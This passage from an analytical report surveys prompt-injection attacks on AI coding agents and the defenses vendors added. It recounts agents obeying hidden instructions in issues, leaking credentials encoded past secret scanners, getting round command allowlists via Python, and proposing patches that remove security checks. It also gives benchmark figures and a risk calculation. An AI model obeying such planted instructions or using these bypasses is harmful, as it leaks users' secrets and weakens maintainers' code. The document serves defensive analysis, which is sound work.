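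| Azure DevOps review | Pull request description | A reviewer asked for a review | All the reviewer's projects | Yes | No | Approval, and a pipeline started in another project |
| False bug report about Django | Issue | The researchers gave it to the agent | A copy of the project | No | Yes | Patch that removed a security check |

### Shared and unusual conditions

In all ten cases, the agent received text from someone whose instructions it should not have followed, and the model followed them. The agent or its user could also do something the attacker could not, such as approve a merge request or read a private project. Removing any one of these conditions would stop every attack in the table, but each is hard to remove. A project that wants help with bug reports has to let the agent read them and give it some power to act on them.

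Nine of the attacks also needed a person to start the agent or ask it something. The exception was the attack on PR-Agent, which answered anyone who could comment.

Only the lock-file backdoor and the false Django report needed a merge, because both aimed to change the program that a project's users run. That gave a reviewer a chance to stop them. Reviewing the final code offers much less protection against an agent that leaks a token or launches a program while it is still working.

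Some conditions applied to only one attack. Khan's attack needed a gap between when an issue was assigned to the agent and when the agent read it, which GitHub closed in July 2025. Orca's needed an editor that downloaded schemas automatically, and Amiet's needed a platform that ran commands it found in comments. Vendors can usually remove such a condition without making the agent less useful, but the model may still follow instructions from the same stranger if they reach it by another route.

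### Filtering hidden text

Five of the demonstrations relied on text that was not visible on the page. A filter that removed all such text would have stopped these five attacks as the researchers ran them, but it would not have affected the Pacman issue or the false Django report.

On December 10, GitHub (2025) announced that its MCP server now filters issues and pull requests by default. The server removes invisible Unicode characters, unsafe HTML tags and attributes, and text hidden in code blocks. In GitHub's example, the server removes a hidden instruction to list the user's private repositories, and the model receives only the harmless line of code beneath it.

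HTML comments ought to be the easiest hiding place to close, but researchers got different results at different times:

| Where Copilot was running | Date | Did HTML comments reach the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat on GitHub's website | Tested June 2025 | Yes |
| Assigned agent | Published August 2025 | No |
| Codespace | Published February 2026 | Yes |
| Assigned agent | Published April 2026 | Yes |

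GitHub's products did not all use the same filter, which explains some of the conflicting results but not those for the assigned agent. GitHub's documentation gives HTML comments as an example of text that this agent does not receive, which matches what Trail of Bits found.

The April 2026 result came from Aonan Guan, a security researcher who worked with two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes attacks on three products. Two of them run in build pipelines and can start without anyone's help. The attack on Copilot required someone to assign it the issue, and it went as follows:

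1. Guan posted an issue with a visible request for some debugging and hid further instructions in an HTML comment.

2. A user who saw only the visible request assigned the issue to Copilot.

3. Copilot listed the programs running on its machine together with their settings, which included credentials, and encoded the list.

4. Copilot saved the encoded list in a file and committed it to a pull request, from which Guan recovered four credentials.

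GitHub had filtered those credentials out of the process that ran the agent's commands, but other processes on the same machine still held them, and Copilot could inspect those processes. The encoding also got the file past GitHub's secret scanner, which looks for the characters that GitHub tokens start with.

ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) repeats Guan's account of GitHub's response. GitHub first closed the report, saying the issue was known and it could not reproduce it. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had meant to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub then reopened the report, paid $500 and said it was looking for ways to restrict the exposure further.

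The replies that Guan quotes concern the credentials and do not explain how the comment reached Copilot. GitHub may have changed its filter after the Trail of Bits test, or the filter may miss some of the ways an issue can reach the agent. If the filter worked when GitHub tried the attack, that would explain why GitHub could not reproduce it, but GitHub may have meant only that it could not reproduce the leak.

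GitHub intends to strip HTML comments from what the assigned agent reads, but this happened in one published test and not in another. Maintainers therefore cannot rely on the filter and should still check an issue's raw text before assigning it to the agent.

### Limiting whose text the agent reads

A project can also keep strangers' text, hidden or visible, from the agent. GitHub already keeps outsiders' comments from the assigned agent, but it still passes on the issue's description, where Trail of Bits, Khan and Guan all put their instructions.

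GitHub introduced lockdown mode, a stricter option for its MCP server, along with the new filter. It applies to public repositories and is off by default. When it is on, the server returns an error if an agent requests an issue or pull request whose author cannot push code to the repository, and it leaves out comments and reviews by people without push access.

With lockdown mode on, Claude would have received an error instead of the Pacman issue. It would have received the same error for a genuine bug report from a user, so the option works much better for handling colleagues' issues than the public's.

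The mode also depends on the server correctly identifying who can push code. The security company Aikido (2026) found that versions up to 1.0.2 could get this wrong and let an attacker's text through. In April 2026, *Fix lockdown mode permission check* (kerobbi, 2026) proposed a different way to get the author's permission level from GitHub. Aikido lists version 1.0.3 as fixed.

kerobbi's change also added the account that GitHub's workflows post under to a list of trusted bots. If a workflow copied an outsider's request into a new issue, lockdown mode might then let the request through, much as the Kings_Herald bot passed on its users' words. Nor does the mode cover private repositories, although the Azure DevOps demonstration assumed an attacker with legitimate access to one project.

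### Limiting access and tools

An access token with a narrower scope reduces what an agent can do after a stranger has tricked it. If the agent connects through MCP, the developer has to choose that scope.

GitHub has made some of those limits easier to set by letting developers enable individual MCP tools, such as the two for reading files and issues, or put the whole server in read-only mode. The company presented tool selection mainly as a way to save space in the model's context, but it also helps with security. Claude published the Pacman owner's private data by opening a pull request, which it could not have done without a tool for writing to GitHub.

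Since January 2026, the server has also left out tools that the token has no permission to use, according to GitHub (2026). This shortens the list of tools but does not restrict the token itself, so a developer with a broad token still gives the agent broad access.

Since August 2025, the server has also scanned the agent's calls to public repositories for exposed credentials and blocked any call that contains them, unless the user chooses to proceed (GitHub, 2025). The scan would not have stopped the Pacman leak, because the leaked salary and plan to move house are not credentials. An attacker might also get past the scan by encoding the credential, as Guan did with the similar scan in Copilot.

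### Restricting the network

Network limits can block a malicious download or stop an agent from sending data to an attacker's server. In the attacks by Trail of Bits and Guan, Copilot's firewall blocked neither the script nor the stolen credentials, because both went through GitHub. Blocking the whole site is not an option, since an agent that works on GitHub could hardly work without access to it.

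The firewall may also leave some network traffic unrestricted. theorydelta's *GitHub Copilot coding agent attack surface has four independent layers* (2026), an unsigned field guide, reports that the firewall restricts network access only for commands Copilot runs, so MCP servers connected to the agent and the steps that prepare its machine can reach any site.

GitLab uses different protections depending on where an agent runs. A flow is a task that agents carry out unattended on a separate machine. According to GitLab, a flow works in a sandbox with network limits but does not wait for human approval, whereas agents that work beside a person have the opposite arrangement:

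| Control | Flows | Chat on GitLab's website | Agents in an editor or on the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Yes | No | No |
| Network limits | Yes | No | No |
| Human approval | None | For changes made through GitLab | For changes made through GitLab and for terminal commands |

GitLab concludes that a flow's restrictions prevent the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted text and unsupervised action. It says the security of chat and editor agents depends mainly on human approval.

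The same documentation describes an attack that a flow's network limits would not necessarily stop. An outsider hides instructions in a merge request that lead a review agent to find an access token and post it as a comment. The flow is still allowed to write to GitLab within its own group of projects, so the token can leak through the merge request without the flow contacting an outside server.

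GitLab also suggests splitting a reviewer into two agents. One reads the merge request and prepares notes but cannot post anything, and the other posts a review from those notes without seeing the original text. This keeps the payload away from the agent that can write to GitLab. But the notes are based on the attacker's text, so they could still contain a false assurance that the code is safe, like the one Legit Security got from Duo.

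### Approvals, held automation and review

The remaining controls make an agent wait for a person. According to GitHub, Copilot cannot mark its own pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it.

In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, Khan complained that GitHub held back workflow runs only for its own agent. Khan argued that companies with competing agents should be able to request the same protection, so that their agents could also change build pipelines safely.

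GitHub has since extended a different protection to other companies' agents. In June, GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) announced that code written on GitHub by Claude and Codex agents now goes through the same automatic checks as Copilot's. The agent tries to fix any problem the checks find before it finishes the pull request.

GitHub says the checks have prevented hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities since October 2025. It does not say how many the checks missed, or whether any they caught came from an attack.

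Automation can also remove an attack's need for a person to assign the issue to Copilot. GitHub lets Copilot start automatically. Strangers cannot currently trigger it, but a project's own automation could pass on their requests.

### Testing the protections

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* is the broadest comparison of how well such protections work. The researchers first checked the software surrounding 40 coding agents for ten security mechanisms each. They confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 of the 400 cases, but in 109 of those it was off until the user enabled it. They confirmed a prompt injection filter in only four agents and could not tell whether another 23 had one.

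They then tested nine mechanisms on six agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and the editor version of GitHub Copilot. All six ran on the model GLM-5.2. In 2,500 runs, the agents worked on 23 programming and analysis tasks while project files, tool descriptions and simulated services contained misleading instructions meant to cause harmful actions.

Each task had one or more checks for the attacker's effects and several for the legitimate work. The rates below are shares of those checks, so they can differ from the share of runs in which an attack succeeded. Each mechanism had its own tasks, so the table is best for comparing results with and without the same mechanism.

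| Mechanism | Attack checks succeeding without it | Attack checks succeeding with it | Task checks passed without it | Task checks passed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the agent's requests | 95.6% | 29.2% | 95.4% | 77.1% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
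| Limits on MCP tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Prompt injection filter (gptme only) | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

Requiring approval made the largest difference, but the approver was another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, which judged every request by fixed criteria. A developer who has already approved fifty harmless requests may check less carefully, and Invariant believes many users stop checking altogether. The effect also varied widely between agents. With approval required, the attacker's effects still occurred in 81.7% of checks for Codex CLI, but in none for Qwen Code.

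Network isolation stopped nearly all the attacks it was tested against, but it also seriously interfered with legitimate work. In one task, the agent had to install packages from an online registry, and the installation secretly sent data to the attacker. Cutting off the network prevented both the theft and the installation. A project that used the same setting to stop an attack like the one by Trail of Bits would have trouble whenever an agent needed a new package.

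Lists of commands had a different weakness. In one run, Qwen Code refused to run the attacker's program directly because it was not on the permitted list, but then ran it through Python, which was on the list. Eykholt and colleagues found a similar gap in the assistant they tested for IBM. The list of forbidden commands did better in this benchmark, but an attacker who knew the list could look for a command it omitted.

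The effect of file limits depended almost entirely on the agent. With Codex CLI, they reduced the rate of successful attack checks from 100% to zero, but with Claude Code the rate stayed at 97.5%.

The injection filter barely helped because it looked for explicit signs of an attack, and these instructions resembled ordinary project steps. The false bug reports by Przymus and colleagues would be hard to filter for the same reason. None of the nine mechanisms checks whether code in a permitted file is safe, so even with perfect results here, the reviewer would still have to catch unsafe code in those files.

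### How closely people review agents' work

Almost every vendor's last protection is a person reading the agent's changes. There is little good evidence on how carefully people do this, and the available studies do not measure deliberate attacks.

Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, examined 4,022 pull requests written by coding agents. They used a language model to look for security smells, patterns that may indicate a weakness, and analyzed some of the results by hand. They found at least one smell in 38.9% of the pull requests. Of the smells, 82.3% concerned the integrity of the software supply chain, the same broad area as the altered lock file. A malicious change attracts less attention if harmless changes often look similarly careless.

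The researchers also looked at passwords and keys that had leaked into the code. Human and automated review together missed 81.1% of them before they entered the project. People working with the agents introduced 67.6% of the genuine leaks themselves, so the finding is better evidence about review than about the agents' own mistakes.

This is discouraging because a password in the code is fairly easy to recognize, certainly easier than one wrong address in a lock file. But Sakib and colleagues do not separate pull requests that someone read carefully from those merged at a glance, so their figure does not measure how likely an attentive reviewer is to miss a backdoor.

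*Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake's Internal Jira* (Nagli, 2026) describes a June 2026 case in which an agent's flawed change got into a public repository of the data company Snowflake. The agent, Copilot Autofix, proposes repairs for security problems and was a co-author of the commit. The change let anyone run commands in the project's build pipeline by opening an issue with a specially written title.

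No attacker had asked for this flaw. The security company Wiz found it five days later with an AI agent that searches for vulnerabilities, and used the flaw to reach Snowflake's internal work-tracking system. Snowflake fixed it the day Wiz reported it and found no sign in its logs that anyone else had exploited it. Nagli attributes the flaw to the AI-generated fix, but whatever review the project carried out also failed to keep the change out.

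### Who is responsible for preventing injection

According to *Copilot or Coconspirator*, GitHub does not consider prompt injection alone a vulnerability. Khan largely agrees, calling it a weakness and arguing that people have to check what they give an agent. On this view, a maintainer who assigns a malicious issue to Copilot has made a mistake, much like a developer who runs a stranger's program without looking at it.

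According to Legit Security, GitLab acknowledged that the injection in Duo was itself a security problem, a broader view of its responsibility than GitHub took. But press reports say GitLab declined to fix injections with no direct harmful effect, which suggests that its position in practice was closer to GitHub's.

Invariant attributes the problem to the design of the whole system, not just to GitHub's MCP server. Guan similarly argues that agents are supposed to read issues and pull requests, so an attacker who uses them is not exploiting an ordinary programming error.

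GitHub also called Guan's finding an architectural limitation, but ThreatCluster quotes GitHub as referring to the way Copilot's machine exposed credentials to programs running on it. GitHub controls that machine and can change it, whereas Invariant was describing a problem that no single company in the chain could solve.

Holding users responsible is most justified when they can see what the agent will receive and know enough to judge it. In Khan's attack they could not see it, since even a maintainer who read the raw text would have found a harmless request. GitHub paid for that report and fixed the race condition, so in practice it accepts responsibility when its own product makes the user's check impossible. Hidden text is less clear-cut, because a maintainer can find it but has no reason to look for it based on what GitHub's page shows.

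A maintainer who can see all of a false bug report may still approve it, because recognizing the danger takes security knowledge. The vendor cannot easily filter out a stranger's bad idea, so most of the responsibility in this case falls on the project. Expecting maintainers to meet that responsibility would be more reasonable if vendors drew their attention to the parts of a patch that weaken a check or change where code comes from.

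### How the conditions combine

A calculation with invented figures shows how much each condition matters. Suppose an attacker posts a malicious issue on a project. There is a 10% chance that a maintainer assigns it to an agent, a 50% chance that the agent then inserts the malicious code, and a 20% chance that someone merges the code without noticing. The attack succeeds only if all three happen:

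0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%

Even if each project has only a 1% chance of being compromised, an attacker who posts malicious issues on 200 projects has about an 87% chance of at least one success, assuming the outcomes are independent. The chance that all 200 projects escape is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

| Change to the starting figures | Chance of success on one project | Chance of at least one success on 200 projects |
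|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 87% |
| Any one of the three chances halved | 0.5% | 63% |
| All three chances halved | 0.125% | 22% |
| Agent obeys 2% of the time instead of 50% | 0.04% | 8% |
| Attack does not need a merge | 5% | Over 99.9% |

Halving any one of these chances halves the risk to each project, but it lowers the attacker's overall chance of success only from 87% to 63%. The attacker can cancel that improvement by posting on 400 projects instead of 200. At the price Przymus and colleagues reported, generating the extra 200 issues would cost about six cents.

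As the last row shows, attacks that bypass the merge are so dangerous because even excellent reviewers cannot lower the risk from code that runs before they see it. Removing the assignment step, so that every issue went straight to an agent, would have a similar effect, raising the chance per project from 1% to 10%.

Many real projects use the same agent, so their outcomes are not independent. Suppose the 50% is the chance that the payload works against that agent everywhere, and that otherwise it works nowhere. The attacker would still expect two successes, but the chance of at least one would fall from 87% to about 49%. If the payload did work, the attacker could expect about four successes, and one update to the shared agent could stop them all.
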